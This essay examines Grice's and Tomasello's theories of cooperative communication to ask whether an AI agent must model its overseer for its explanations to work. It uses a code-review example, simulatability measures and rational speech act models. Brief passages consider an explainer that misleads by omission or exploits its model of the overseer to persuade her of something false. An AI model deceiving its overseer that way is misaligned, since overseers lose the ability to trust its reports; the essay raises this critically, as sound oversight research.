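# Do theories of cooperative communication tell us what makes an AI system's explanation work for its human overseers?

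## What an explanation has to do for an overseer

An AI system explains itself when it gives a person an account of why it gave an answer or took an action. The account may be prose, a list of the inputs that mattered most, or a record of the system's intermediate reasoning. Research on producing such accounts is called explainable AI. Theories of cooperative communication, which come from philosophy and developmental psychology, describe how one person gets another to understand something. The philosopher Paul Grice held that a speaker means something by intending to affect a listener and intending the listener to recognise that intention. The psychologist Michael Tomasello and others hold that children communicate this way because they share goals with their partners and keep track of what those partners know. If explanation between people works this way, builders of AI systems may be able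 to learn from these theories what a good explanation requires, and in particular whether the system needs a model of the person receiving it.

That person is here an overseer, someone who must judge, correct or approve what an AI system does. Suppose a company has an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) review changes to its code. A programmer submits a change that speeds up a file-sharing service. The service currently checks a database on every request to see whether the user may open the file. The change would let it reuse the result for ten minutes. The agent rejects the change, saying that a user who has just lost access could keep opening files for up to ten minutes. The maintainer, who is responsible for the code, must decide whether to accept that reason or overrule the agent.

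The agent's reason might only convince her that the change is bad. It might also help her check this by taking away a test user's access, requesting a file a minute later and seeing whether it opens. It might teach her something about the subject, such as that any stored permission is out of date as soon as someone revokes it, which she can then apply to code the agent has never seen. Or it might teach her about the agent, so that she can predict that it will also reject a change that stores permissions for thirty seconds and will approve one that stores only users' display names. Belief in the answer, a check on the answer, understanding of the subject and understanding of the model often occur together, but a confident and mistaken reason could produce only the belief.

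Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) drew similar distinctions in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, after reviewing 32 papers that measured how well explanations help people. Every quantitative measure they found concerned one of three functions. The first, *f*, gives the correct answer for each input. The second, *g*, gives the model's answer. The third, model error or *z*, marks the inputs where *f* and *g* differ. A person has an approximation of each function, and understanding is how close that approximation is to the real function. In the code case, *f* sorts changes into safe and unsafe, *g* sorts them into those the agent passes and those it rejects, and the maintainer is trying to find out whether *z* marks this particular change. Belief has no function of its own in this scheme, and it matters instead whether people follow the model when it is right and refuse when it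 is wrong.

People in different jobs need to understand different functions. According to Chen and colleagues, a doctor or loan officer mainly needs to understand *f*, an auditor needs to know whether *g* and its errors comply with the law, and a developer looks for errors so that they can change *g*. The maintainer's needs are most like the doctor's when she is deciding about one change, and become more like the auditor's when she has to decide how many of the agent's verdicts to accept without reviewing them.

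The main theoretical result of Chen and colleagues is that explanations can by themselves improve a person's grasp of *g*, but can improve her grasp of *f* or of the model's errors only if she brings some knowledge of the task. Explanations mostly derive from *g* because they describe how the model reached its output. From the agent's reason, the maintainer learns that the agent objects to stale permissions. Whether ten minutes of stale permissions is a fault depends on facts about the service. It would be serious for hospital records and perhaps trivial for a shared folder of recipes. Chen and colleagues also ran experiments, in which people agreed with the model's labels more often when the researchers had removed anything from the task that participants could have intuitions about. When participants did have intuitions, they agreed more often if the explanation fitted them. Chen and colleagues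 say the experiments do not directly substantiate the theorems, but both suggest that what an explanation does for an overseer depends on what she already knows.

### Checking without understanding

A recent proof in mathematics is a very clear example of a result that has been checked without giving people an understanding of it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open conjecture about prime numbers. He had produced the proof with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

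*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the two communities checked Alpöge's proof. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools compared the theorem at the end of the code with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. Finally, several proof checkers, some from third parties and in different programming languages, checked an exported copy of the proof. None of these steps required anyone to follow the argument, and the announcement ends by looking forward to work that will help explain the proof's new ideas. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Alpöge had published no ordinary-language account with the code, and that the written version would run to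 some 60,000 pages.

The check did require people to understand what the hypothesis states and what the checking tools establish, but that is much less to understand. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to reading such announcements, warns that Lean code written by an AI needs several tests before anyone relies on it. It adds that nobody had yet run these tests systematically on many recent results, including those among the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026.

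A reader can have good grounds for believing a result without seeing why it is true. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes theorems that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He does not count himself as knowing a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an ordinary proof gives its reader reasons that do not rest on anyone's testimony, because the reader can in principle check it alone. A machine can check a formal proof whether or not any human finds it intelligible. The distinction holds even though mathematicians do not always meet Friedman's strict standard among themselves; De Toffoli and Duede grant that mathematicians routinely trust colleagues for tools from other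 fields.

Mathematicians also disagree about how much the gap matters. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao et al., 2026), a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed in a reply that understanding is the point, but argued that what counts as understanding changes over time and that it may take many mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”*, 2026). The gap can close, as it did when human experts unpacked an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

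The maintainer's test with the revoked user resembles the Lean check on a small scale. It settles whether the agent is right about this change, which is enough for some purposes, but it does little to prepare her for the next one. Unlike the mathematicians, she also has no agreed statement of what must be shown. Nobody has written down in full what makes a change to a file-sharing service acceptable, so she can test the parts someone has stated and must use judgment for the rest.

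### Measuring what a reader has learned

An explanation transfers understanding when it improves what the listener can predict or do in new cases without help. ("Speaker" and "listener" here mean whoever produces an explanation and whoever receives it, in speech or in text.) The cases must be new because the maintainer could repeat the agent's reason word for word and still be unable to handle the next change. She must manage without help because otherwise she might decide well only while the agent is there to ask. The explanation must also cause the improvement, so what she already knew doesn't count.

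The usual test of whether an explanation helps someone understand a model is counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a reader of the explanation can predict the model's output on a changed input. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) traces the comparison of predictions with and without an explanation to work by Doshi-Velez and Kim in 2017 and by Hase and Bansal in 2020. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) set out a version for language models. A person sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, and forms a mental model of how the model behaves. Given a new input, the person either predicts the output or cannot tell what the model would do. A good explanation has to be precise, meaning that the predictions it leads to are correct, and general, meaning that it supports predictions beyond the original input. "I rejected this change because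 it is risky" is not general, because the maintainer still cannot tell what the model would do with almost any other change.

Precision can fail even when the original answer is right. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether dolphins swim. The model answers yes and explains that all aquatic animals swim. The user will then expect it to answer yes for starfish too. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the user about the model.

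Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, give the measure in its simplest form. A predictor sees the original input, the model's answer to it and a changed input, and guesses the model's answer to the changed input. Then the predictor guesses again with the explanation added. The effect of the explanation is the difference:

Δ = score with the explanation − score without it

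With invented numbers, the maintainer's case might look like this:

- Changed versions of the code that she sees: 20
- Agent's verdicts she predicts correctly without the explanation: 11, or 55%
- Agent's verdicts she predicts correctly with the explanation: 16, or 80%
- Δ = 80 − 55 = 25 percentage points

Because of the subtraction, the explanation gets no credit for the 55% she could manage already. Δ can be negative if an explanation misleads the reader. A human reader who makes both sets of guesses may improve through practice alone, so a careful study needs a comparison group or fresh cases. Hong and Roth avoided this problem by using another language model as the predictor, but whether a model can stand in for a person is a separate question.

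A high Δ does not mean that the agent is good. An agent that rejected every change containing the word "cache", and openly gave that as its reason, would be very easy to predict but a poor reviewer. To measure understanding of the subject, we would have to score the maintainer's own judgments of new changes against the correct verdicts, again with and without the explanation. In practice, the two kinds of understanding are hard to separate. In Hong and Roth's task, which was answering questions about a passage of text, one model's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from what the reasoning revealed about the passage.

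### Where a model of the listener can sit

For a long time, people working on explainable AI mostly relied on their own sense of what a good explanation looks like. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of more than 250 social science publications, marks the field's turn to research on how people explain things to each other. Miller borrowed the phrase "the inmates running the asylum" to complain that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

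Several of Miller's findings apply to the maintainer. People ask why one thing happened instead of another. For example, she may want to know why the agent rejected this change when last week it approved one that stored display names. People also expect one or two selected causes, rarely the full list, and find causes more satisfying than statistics. Miller also described explanation as social, a transfer of knowledge that people present "relative to the explainer's beliefs about the explainee's beliefs". His evidence concerns people explaining to people, and he offered it as a starting point for AI. His work left open whether an AI system has to hold such beliefs or only has to produce text that works as if it did.

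A listener model is anything on the speaker's side that represents what the listener knows, wants or misunderstands, and shapes the explanation accordingly. The explainer itself can hold this model during the exchange. For example, the maintainer's question shows that she thinks the service rechecks permissions every minute anyway, and the agent notices the mistake and corrects it before going on.

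Training can also adapt a model's explanations to its readers. Developers might reward a model for explanations that improved readers' predictions, and the model would learn to write for readers of that kind without representing anything about the individual reader. The choice of reader would then matter a good deal. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from trained models helped weaker language models predict behaviour but misled stronger ones.

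The people who design an explanation's format can also be the ones who model the listener. One of Hong and Roth's formats is a fixed template, "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", with the most influential sentences from the passage filled in. The program that fills it in has no model of the reader. Hong and Roth thought about readers beforehand, when they decided to try whole sentences as well as single words.

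Researchers disagree about what an overseer needs from an AI system's explanation. Some hold that the explainer must model her during the exchange, because overseers differ in what they need to be told and no fixed text can cover it all. Others think that training or sensible design is enough, and that the explainer needs only a simple model of its listener, or none. A third group doubts that she should rely on the explainer to be cooperative, since one that knows what she will find convincing could use that knowledge to persuade her of something false. They think she needs evidence she can check for herself, and that only the people who choose the form of that evidence have to consider what she can follow.

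## How Grice and Tomasello explain cooperative communication

### Two kinds of meaning

Grice's theory begins by separating two relations that the word "mean" covers. Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, called the first natural meaning, as when a doctor says that a patient's spots mean measles, and the second non-natural meaning, as when a passenger says that three rings on the bell of a bus mean the bus is full. The spots can't mean measles unless the patient has measles, but the rings can mean the bus is full even if the conductor has made a mistake and it isn't. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

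Moore, in *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development*, uses the example of dark clouds that mean rain. Anyone who knows about weather can infer rain from the clouds, though nobody put them there to prompt that inference. Non-natural meaning, by contrast, depends on what somebody was trying to do. It isn't limited to language, since a gesture can have it even if no convention fixes its meaning.

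The code review contains something close to both natural and non-natural meaning. If the maintainer's test user can still open the file after losing access, that means, in the natural sense, that the service is relying on an old permission. The agent's comment about the ten-minute delay could be clear and still be false. People disagree about whether an AI agent can have the intentions that non-natural meaning requires, but treating it as a speaker for now makes the theory easier to explain.

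### The intentions behind an utterance

Grice reached his definition of meaning by finding counterexamples to simpler ones. He concluded that a speaker must intend the listener to recognise what she is trying to do, because intending to make someone believe something is not enough. For example, a man might leave B's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective will suspect B. The detective may well do so, but nobody has told him anything, and the trick works only as long as he doesn't see through it.

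Grice thought that this was still too loose. He compared showing Mr X a photograph of another man being too familiar with Mrs X to showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had come across it by accident, but the drawing would do so only if he thought Grice was informing him of something and not just doodling. Grice concluded that only the drawing has non-natural meaning, because Mr X's recognition of Grice's intention helps to produce the belief only in that case. In his 1957 definition, to mean something is to intend an effect on an audience by means of their recognising that intention.

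The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming motorist at night. The motorist works out that she must want him to believe his own lights are off, and that if she wants this, they probably are. His recognition of her intention is part of his reason for believing that his lights are off. Grice insisted that this recognition must be a reason and not merely a cause. If a man automatically blushed whenever he recognised a particular grunt as a request to blush, the grunt would cause the blush but would not, in Grice's view, mean anything.

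Philosophers have since revised the definition. In the version that Moore adopts, a speaker means something by an utterance, which may be a gesture, if and only if there is some listener for whom she:

1. intends the listener to produce a particular response,
2. intends the listener to recognise that intention, and
3. does not intend to deceive the listener about either of these intentions.

This version no longer requires that recognizing the speaker's intention help persuade the audience, so someone who openly shows Mr X the photograph now counts as meaning something by it. The photograph is still evidence no matter who produced it or why, while the drawing is evidence only to the extent that Mr X can trust the person who drew it.

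The condition about deception covers only the speaker's intentions, not the truth of what she says. Someone who tells a plain lie can meet all three conditions, because she wants her listener to believe it and wants him to see that she wants him to believe it. Her utterance can therefore have non-natural meaning even though it is dishonest.

The response a speaker intends can also vary. In 1957 Grice assumed that someone who states a fact intends the listener to believe it. By 1968, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held instead that the speaker intends the listener to think that the speaker believes it. On the later view, the agent's comment would have its intended effect if the maintainer came to think the agent judged the change unsafe, even if she did not yet agree.

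These intentions are intricate when spelled out in full. Suppose a woman points at the ground to tell a man that there are tubers to dig up. On an influential reading by the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, the man has to grasp that she intends him to believe that she intends him to believe that there are tubers there. Moore argues that much simpler thoughts would be enough. Grice himself did not think that people go through all this consciously, and said he did not want to fill our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He thought we judge what speakers intend much as we judge what anyone intends, from what is usual and what fits their obvious purpose. For example, we assume that a man who calls for a pump at a fire does not want a bicycle pump.

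### Maxims and implicature

Nothing so far requires the speaker to be helpful. Cooperation enters with Grice's theory of conversation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* treats as a separate strand of his work. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice observed that conversations are usually cooperative efforts to some degree, with a purpose or at least a direction that everyone taking part accepts. His cooperative principle is that each person should contribute what that purpose requires at that stage. He grouped the more specific rules, or maxims, under four headings:

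- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false or have too little evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

Grice thought these expectations also apply outside conversation. If someone is helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect them to hand me four, not two or six. If they are helping me make a cake and I need sugar, I don't expect them to hand me salt.

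The cooperation Grice had in mind can be quite limited. Two people mending a car share the immediate aim of getting it to run, but each may be planning to drive off and leave the other stranded. Grice also did not settle why people should follow the maxims. He considered treating conversation as a kind of contract but gave up the idea, partly because it does not fit quarrels or letters. He hoped instead to show that following the maxims is rational for anyone who cares about giving and receiving information or influencing others, but he was not certain he could.

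The main use of the maxims is to explain how people convey more than they say. Grice called what a speaker conveys in this way an implicature. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the student's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The teacher must know more than this, and knows that the reader wants more. The reader concludes that the teacher thinks the student is no good at philosophy but does not want to say so.

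The agent's comment on the code works similarly. It mentions the ten-minute delay but does not say that ten minutes is too long. The maintainer can work that out by following Grice's general pattern:

1. The agent has given the ten-minute delay as its reason for rejecting the change.
2. She has no grounds for thinking that it is ignoring the maxims.
3. The delay would be irrelevant to the verdict unless the agent thought such a delay unacceptable in this service.
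4. The agent knows that she can see this, and has done nothing to stop her from thinking it.
5. It therefore intends her to think that ten minutes is too long here, or is at least willing to let her think so, and that is what the comment implicates.

The maintainer needs more than the meanings of the words to get this far. Grice's list of what a listener draws on includes the context, other background knowledge, and the assumption that both parties have all of this available and know that they do. That assumption could easily be false in the code case. If the maintainer knows that the service holds only recipes, and suspects that the agent doesn't know this, she has good reason to discount the implicature even if she accepts what the comment literally says.

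A speaker can also cancel an implicature. The agent could have added "though that may be acceptable for your users" without contradicting itself. What someone implicates can be false even when everything she says is true, so true statements can mislead. Suppose the agent had also noticed that the change could delete files but left this out. The maintainer, assuming that the agent was following the maxim of quantity, would take the stale permissions to be the worst problem. Grice distinguished this sort of quiet violation, which is liable to mislead, from a blatant one like the teacher's, which the reader can see and interpret. A speaker can also opt out openly by saying that her lips are sealed, or face a conflict between two maxims. Someone who says that a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" may be giving less information than the listener needs because she doesn't know the town.

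### Common ground and shared goals

Grice worked mainly from examples of adults talking. Tomasello, Carpenter and Liszkowski, in *A New Look at Infant Pointing*, applied his ideas to a gesture that infants begin to use at around 11 or 12 months, before they have much language. Pointing makes a good test because the gesture carries little information. Suppose a man is walking down the street with a friend, talking about the weather, and he stops and points at a bicycle leaning against a tree. She will be baffled, because he could mean the whole bicycle, its colour or its seat, and he could be suggesting that she buy it, asking her to steal it or warning her that her former boyfriend is nearby.

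The friends lack common ground, meaning things that speaker and listener both take for granted and know they share. Suppose she has been thinking of buying a certain kind of tyre, has told nobody, and sees that the bicycle has those tyres. She will still not conclude that he is pointing at them, because as far as she knows he has no idea that she wants them. Even if he had found out by reading her diary, that would help only if they both knew he had.

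Common ground can come from a shared history or from belonging to the same community, so strangers can have some too. Its most direct source is joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and both know it. With enough common ground, speakers can leave nearly everything unsaid. For example, a dentist may hold out her hand, and an assistant who knows the procedure will put the right instrument in it.

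Common ground also helps a listener work out the speaker's motive. For example, a man might point out a set of keys to a woman. If both know that she has lost her keys, he is offering help. If both know that he has lost his, he is asking her to fetch them. Tomasello and colleagues hold that the basic motives for communicating are cooperative. A speaker may want to inform the listener of something useful or interesting, ask for help, or share a feeling. Speaker and listener also trust each other to make an honest effort to get the message across.

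On their account, all of this depends on shared intentionality, the capacity to form joint goals and joint attention with a partner. They illustrate it with a game in which an adult hides a toy in one of two buckets and then points to the right one. Infants of 14 months find the toy, presumably because they and the adult both know that the infant is looking for it and that the adult wants to help. Great apes typically follow the point to the correct bucket but don't understand how it relates to their search, so they fail to find the food hidden there.

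### Knowing the listener and wanting to help

Grice and Tomasello thus require a speaker to have some knowledge of the listener and some kind of motive, and how much of each is needed varies between parts of the theory.

| Part of the theory | What the speaker must know about the listener | What the speaker must want |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning something by an utterance | That the listener has some chance of recognising the intention | A response, without hiding that she wants it |
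| Quantity, relation and manner | What the listener already knows, needs and can follow | To serve the purpose of the conversation |
| Quality | Very little | To say only what is true and well supported |
| Implicature | What the listener is able to work out | To convey something beyond the words |
| Common ground and joint attention | What they both know or are attending to, and know they share | Nothing in particular |
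| Joint goals | What the listener is trying to achieve | To achieve it together |
| Motive to help | What the listener is missing | That the listener should succeed |

A speaker can know what a listener knows and expects without having any motive to help her. A confidence trickster needs this knowledge to deceive his victim. A kind stranger who directs a visitor by way of "the old post office", which closed decades ago, wants to help but misjudges what the visitor knows. A listener model supplies only the knowledge, so even a perfect one would not determine what the speaker wants to do with it.

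### What infants' pointing shows

Psychologists disagree about how much of this is present in infants. On a lean interpretation, an infant points to make an adult do something, such as fetch a toy or pay attention. On a rich one, the infant points to change what the adult knows. Liszkowski, Carpenter and Tomasello (2008) tested the rich interpretation in *Twelve-month-olds communicate helpfully and appropriately for knowledgeable and ignorant partners* by varying what the adult had seen.

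In their first experiment, 28 infants watched an adult use two pieces of office equipment, such as an ink stamp and a tape dispenser. She then let one slide to the floor on one side of the table and watched it go. While her back was turned, the other object went down a slide on the opposite side. She turned back, looked puzzled and asked where "it" was, without looking towards either object. If the infants were telling her what she did not know, they would point to the object she had not seen fall. They pointed to that object first in 37% of trials and to the other first in 26%.

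This is weak evidence. The difference was statistically significant only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction (p = .047). It also appeared only for the object that fell second. For the object that fell first, infants pointed less often overall, and about equally whether or not the adult had seen it fall. Liszkowski and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested afterwards that the infants might have forgotten the earlier fall or found it too hard to follow two objects and an adult at once.

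The second experiment was simpler and gave a clearer result. The adult sorted some dull objects, and one fell to the floor while she was either watching or looking away. In both conditions she then acted puzzled. Infants pointed to the object in 47% of trials when she had missed the fall and 8% when she had seen it (p = .025). Most of this difference appeared before she asked any question. The infants had little to gain, since nobody gave them the object or did anything interesting with it, so the result is evidence about their motive to help as well as their understanding of what the adult knew.

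However, this evidence comes from only 21 infants, ten in one condition and eleven in the other, because the researchers excluded nine of the original 30 for fussiness. The infants also only had to track what the adult had seen, which may not require understanding belief. A multi-laboratory study has since tested whether toddlers distinguish a person who knows something from one who does not, using a much larger sample.

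In *Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points to Satisfy the Epistemic Needs*, Tauzin, Call and Gergely studied how 18-month-olds point, as well as how often. An infant may point repeatedly just because she has not yet got what she wants, as dogs and apes do, without considering what her partner knows. The researchers therefore made ordinary points ambiguous by putting a toy the infant wanted directly behind another object, so that a straight point would seem to indicate the nearer one. Many of the 24 infants in the first experiment solved this problem by raising an arm to point over the nearer object or by pointing from the side. The infants used these modified points 68% of the time when the toy was behind the other object, 24% when it was in the same place with nothing in front of it, and 9% when it was the nearer of the two.

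Two further experiments, with 48 infants each, varied what the partner knew. An adult covered both objects with identical cups. In one experiment, either this adult or a second one, who had not seen where the toy was, then came in and asked for it. In the other, somebody swapped the two objects, and the adult who asked for the toy had either watched the swap or been out of the room and so was wrong about where it was.

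| | Partner knew the location | Partner did not know, or was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner uninformed:** pointed at the right cup | 48% | 70% |
| **Partner uninformed:** modified point, toy behind | 24% | 37% |
| **Partner misinformed:** pointed at the right cup | 51% | 75% |
| **Partner misinformed:** modified point, toy behind | 20% | 54% |

When the toy was in front, infants did not use more modified points for an uninformed partner, so they were not just making more effort with her in general. The experiment with the swap is better controlled, because in the other one the uninformed partner was also a different person from the one who had just left, and that change might have made the infants livelier.

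Puzzlingly, when their partner already knew, the infants pointed at the right cup only about half the time, even though the adult always took whichever object they had pointed to, so a careless point could lose them the toy. Tauzin and colleagues think the infants saw no need to tell the adult what she already knew. That fits the theory well, but the infants might instead have been less engaged in those trials. The researchers again excluded many infants. In the experiment with the swap, they analysed 48 and left out another 28, nearly all for pointing in too few trials. They also found that infants pointed at the right cup more often for a misinformed partner than for an uninformed one (p = .046), but this comparison was exploratory and between different groups of infants.

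These experiments provide less evidence about the motive to help than the 2008 study does, because the infants were asking for a toy they wanted to see in action, and informing the adult was a way of getting it. The results do support the claim about knowledge, that children this young adjust a message to what their partner has and has not seen.

In an earlier study with a similar set-up, great apes also changed how they pointed when the food they wanted was further away, but they did so no more often for a person who had not seen the food being hidden than for one who had. In other experiments, though, apes keep track of what a person knows and use it to predict what that person will do. They seem to have information about their partner that they do not use to shape their signals to her, and without that use the information would not amount to a listener model.

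## The case that an AI system must model its overseer to explain itself

Great apes seem to know things about a person that they do not use when they point for her. Some researchers think an AI system must use what it knows about a person for its explanations to work, because what she needs to hear depends on what she already believes. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) put this view strongly in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. Earlier systems had mostly explained a plan by showing why it was correct according to the system's own model of the task. Chakraborti and colleagues called this a soliloquy and thought it "wholly inadequate" when the person's model differs a lot from the system's, as it does in most realistic cases. They define an explanation as a set of suggested changes to the person's model, after which the system's plan is the best one according to that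 model.

For example, the maintainer wrongly thinks that the service rechecks permissions every minute. The agent could give her a page of true statements about stored permissions, and she might still think the change harmless because she assumes the recheck will catch any problem. The agent needs to tell her that the service has no such recheck.

The argument applies well beyond this case. An agent's full reasons for a verdict are usually too long to read, so it has to choose which to give. The right choice depends on where the overseer's beliefs differ from the facts, and the agent can't learn that from the code alone, so it has to model her too.

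### How the rational speech act model works

The rational speech act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, expresses this kind of reasoning in equations. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it with a simple game. A speaker has to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square for a listener, using only one of the words "blue", "green", "square" and "circle".

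The model starts with a literal listener, L0, who takes words at face value. He has a prior, meaning a probability for each possible state of the world before he hears anything. When he hears a message, he rules out every state in which it is false and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

L0(state | message) ∝ prior(state) × truth(message, state)

Truth is 1 if the message is true in that state and 0 if it is false, and ∝ means "is proportional to". If the listener starts with equal probabilities, he considers the blue square and the blue circle equally likely after hearing "blue", and is certain of the blue circle after hearing "circle".

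The speaker knows the true state and works out what each message would do to this listener. She chooses between messages with these probabilities:

S(message | state) ∝ exp(α[ln L0(state | message) − cost(message)])

The logarithm is 0 if the message would make the listener certain of the truth, and becomes more negative as the probability he would give the truth falls. The cost covers things like length. The number α sets how reliably the speaker picks the message with the highest score. Suppose she wants to pick out the blue circle and all the words have the same cost. She says "circle" two-thirds of the time and "blue" one-third of the time when α = 1, but says "circle" about 94% of the time when α = 4.

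Finally, a pragmatic listener, L1, reasons about this speaker:

L1(state | message) ∝ prior(state) × S(message | state)

If the listener hears "blue", he reasons that a speaker who meant the blue circle would more often have said "circle". With α = 1, he therefore gives the blue square a probability of 60% and the blue circle 40%. This is an implicature of the kind Grice described, expressed as a probability.

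Scontras and colleagues show that the speaker's formula captures three of Grice's maxims. She never chooses a false message if a true one is available (quality), she favours messages that rule out more states (quantity), and she avoids messages that take more effort to produce (manner). The basic model leaves out the maxim of relation, because the speaker ignores what the listener will do with the information.

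To use the formula, the speaker needs to know the listener's prior and which words he understands. In the game with coloured shapes, both are the same for everybody, so she can simulate a listener without knowing anything about the person she is talking to. She needs to know about that particular listener only if listeners differ.

### A specialist and a novice

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when they do differ. The agent has rejected another change, and there are three possible causes. The true one is a race condition, which means that two requests can alter the same record at the same moment. The agent can send one of three messages:

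- **Vague:** "This change is unsafe", at a cost of 0.
- **Technical:** "This change creates a race condition", at a cost of 0.5.
- **Glossed:** the technical message with an explanation of the term, at a cost of 1.

A specialist who has seen the code already gives the true cause a probability of 0.8. A novice gives it 1/3 and does not know the technical term, so he learns no more from the technical message than from the vague one. Each message's score is the logarithm of the probability the reader gives the true cause after reading it, minus the message's cost.

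| Message | Specialist's belief in the true cause | Score | Novice's belief in the true cause | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.8 | **−0.22** | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| Technical | 1 | −0.50 | 1/3 | −1.60 |
| Glossed | 1 | −1.00 | 1 | **−1.00** |

The vague message is best for the specialist and the glossed one for the novice, so the agent has to know which of them it is addressing to choose the best message. The novice's result is close, since the formula would favour leaving him uninformed if the gloss cost more than 1.10. The specialist's result also depends on the costs, because the vague message leaves her with a 20% chance of being wrong about the cause. If certainty mattered more to her, so that all the costs counted for only a quarter as much, the technical message would be best for her, scoring −0.125 against −0.22 for the vague one.

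The agent could also send the glossed message to everyone. Both readers would then be certain of the true cause, though the specialist would read a few words she did not need. In this example, a listener model saves the specialist that extra reading, but the agent can inform both readers without one.

Material that helps beginners can stop helping people who know more, or even hinder them, which psychologists call "expertise reversal". *The expertise reversal effect* reports an experiment in which 104 students with no experience of the subject learned about gradient descent, a method of mathematical optimisation, from animations. The researchers first taught some of them enough to count as relative experts. Adding text that explained the animations improved novices' scores on tests of retention and transfer, and the experiment replicated the reversal effect. A gloss for everyone could therefore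 reduce a specialist's understanding as well as take up their time.

Glossing everything also stops working when explanations get longer. Suppose an explanation contains 20 technical terms, the reader doesn't know two of them, and he has time to read only ten glosses. If the agent picks ten terms at random, it has a 24% chance of covering both unknown terms and the same chance of covering neither. To do better, it needs information about which terms he is likely to find hard, so in practice it needs some model of the reader.

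The agent's model of its overseer need not be specific to that person. If most readers stumble over the same few terms, a list of those terms is enough, and a person could write it in advance. A fixed list fails when more than ten terms are each unfamiliar to at least one of the agent's readers. A database engineer who is new to security and a security engineer who is new to databases might easily need different terms explained, so the agent would have to know something about who was reading.

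### Explaining why something happened

*Cooperative Explanation as Rational Communication* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2024) extends the rational speech act model to "why?" questions. People often ask "why?" because something surprised them, so the question is evidence about what they wrongly believe. In the extended model, when Bob asks his friend Alice why an event happened, she infers which mistaken beliefs would have made it surprising to him, taking into account that he asked nothing about earlier events. She then chooses what to say by how far it would reduce his surprise, both now and later, minus a penalty for length and a "social cost" for telling him things he already knows, which he might find patronising.

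Chandra and colleagues tested the model with 100 people, using a map of a small town. Alice is taking Bob to a shop for a snack, and up to four unusual things may be true, such as that the main street is closed or that she needs cash. At some point Bob asks why they are going that way, and participants chose which facts Alice should mention in her answer. The researchers compared the participants' choices in 15 scenarios with the predictions of the full model and of versions with a part removed or changed.

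| Version of the model | Fit to people's choices (r², where 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Full model | 0.88 |
| Alice always assumes that Bob thinks nothing unusual is going on | 0.86 |
| Alice ignores what might confuse Bob later | 0.81 |
| No social cost, but an extra layer of reasoning about the listener | 0.73 |
| No social cost | 0.51 |

The model fit almost as well when Alice assumed a fixed, uninformed Bob instead of working out what Bob in particular believed. This counts against the view that a speaker must model the individual listener. Removing the social cost reduced the fit much more. That cost depends on an estimate of what Bob already knows, but the estimate could come from the same fixed assumption.

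However, the task gave Alice little to infer. Bob could have only 16 combinations of beliefs, and the researchers gave one of them, that nothing unusual was going on, a much higher prior probability than the rest. The inference still mattered in some scenarios. In one, Bob says nothing when they walk east, away from the nearer shop, and asks why only when they turn south. His silence suggests that he already knows the nearer shop is closed, so it is more useful for Alice to say that she does not need cash. People preferred that answer, and only the version of the model with the inference predicted this. Overseers of AI systems probably differ from each other far more than the possible versions of Bob did.

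Chandra and colleagues also describe a tool that explains surprising results in the programming language JavaScript. For example, adding two empty lists produces an empty piece of text, when most programmers would expect an error. If a user asks why, the tool searches for a mistaken version of the language's rules that would have led the user to expect something else. It then explains the rule that the user seems to have misunderstood. The tool can do this because its designers gave it a stock of common misconceptions to build from.

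### Explaining for a purpose

A listener model can cover what a person is trying to do as well as what he believes. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, consider a listener who asks "why?" because the answer may help him make decisions. They measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves those decisions:

goodness = expected reward with the explanation − expected reward without it

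This has the same form as the measure Δ that Hong and Roth used, with rewards in place of correct predictions.

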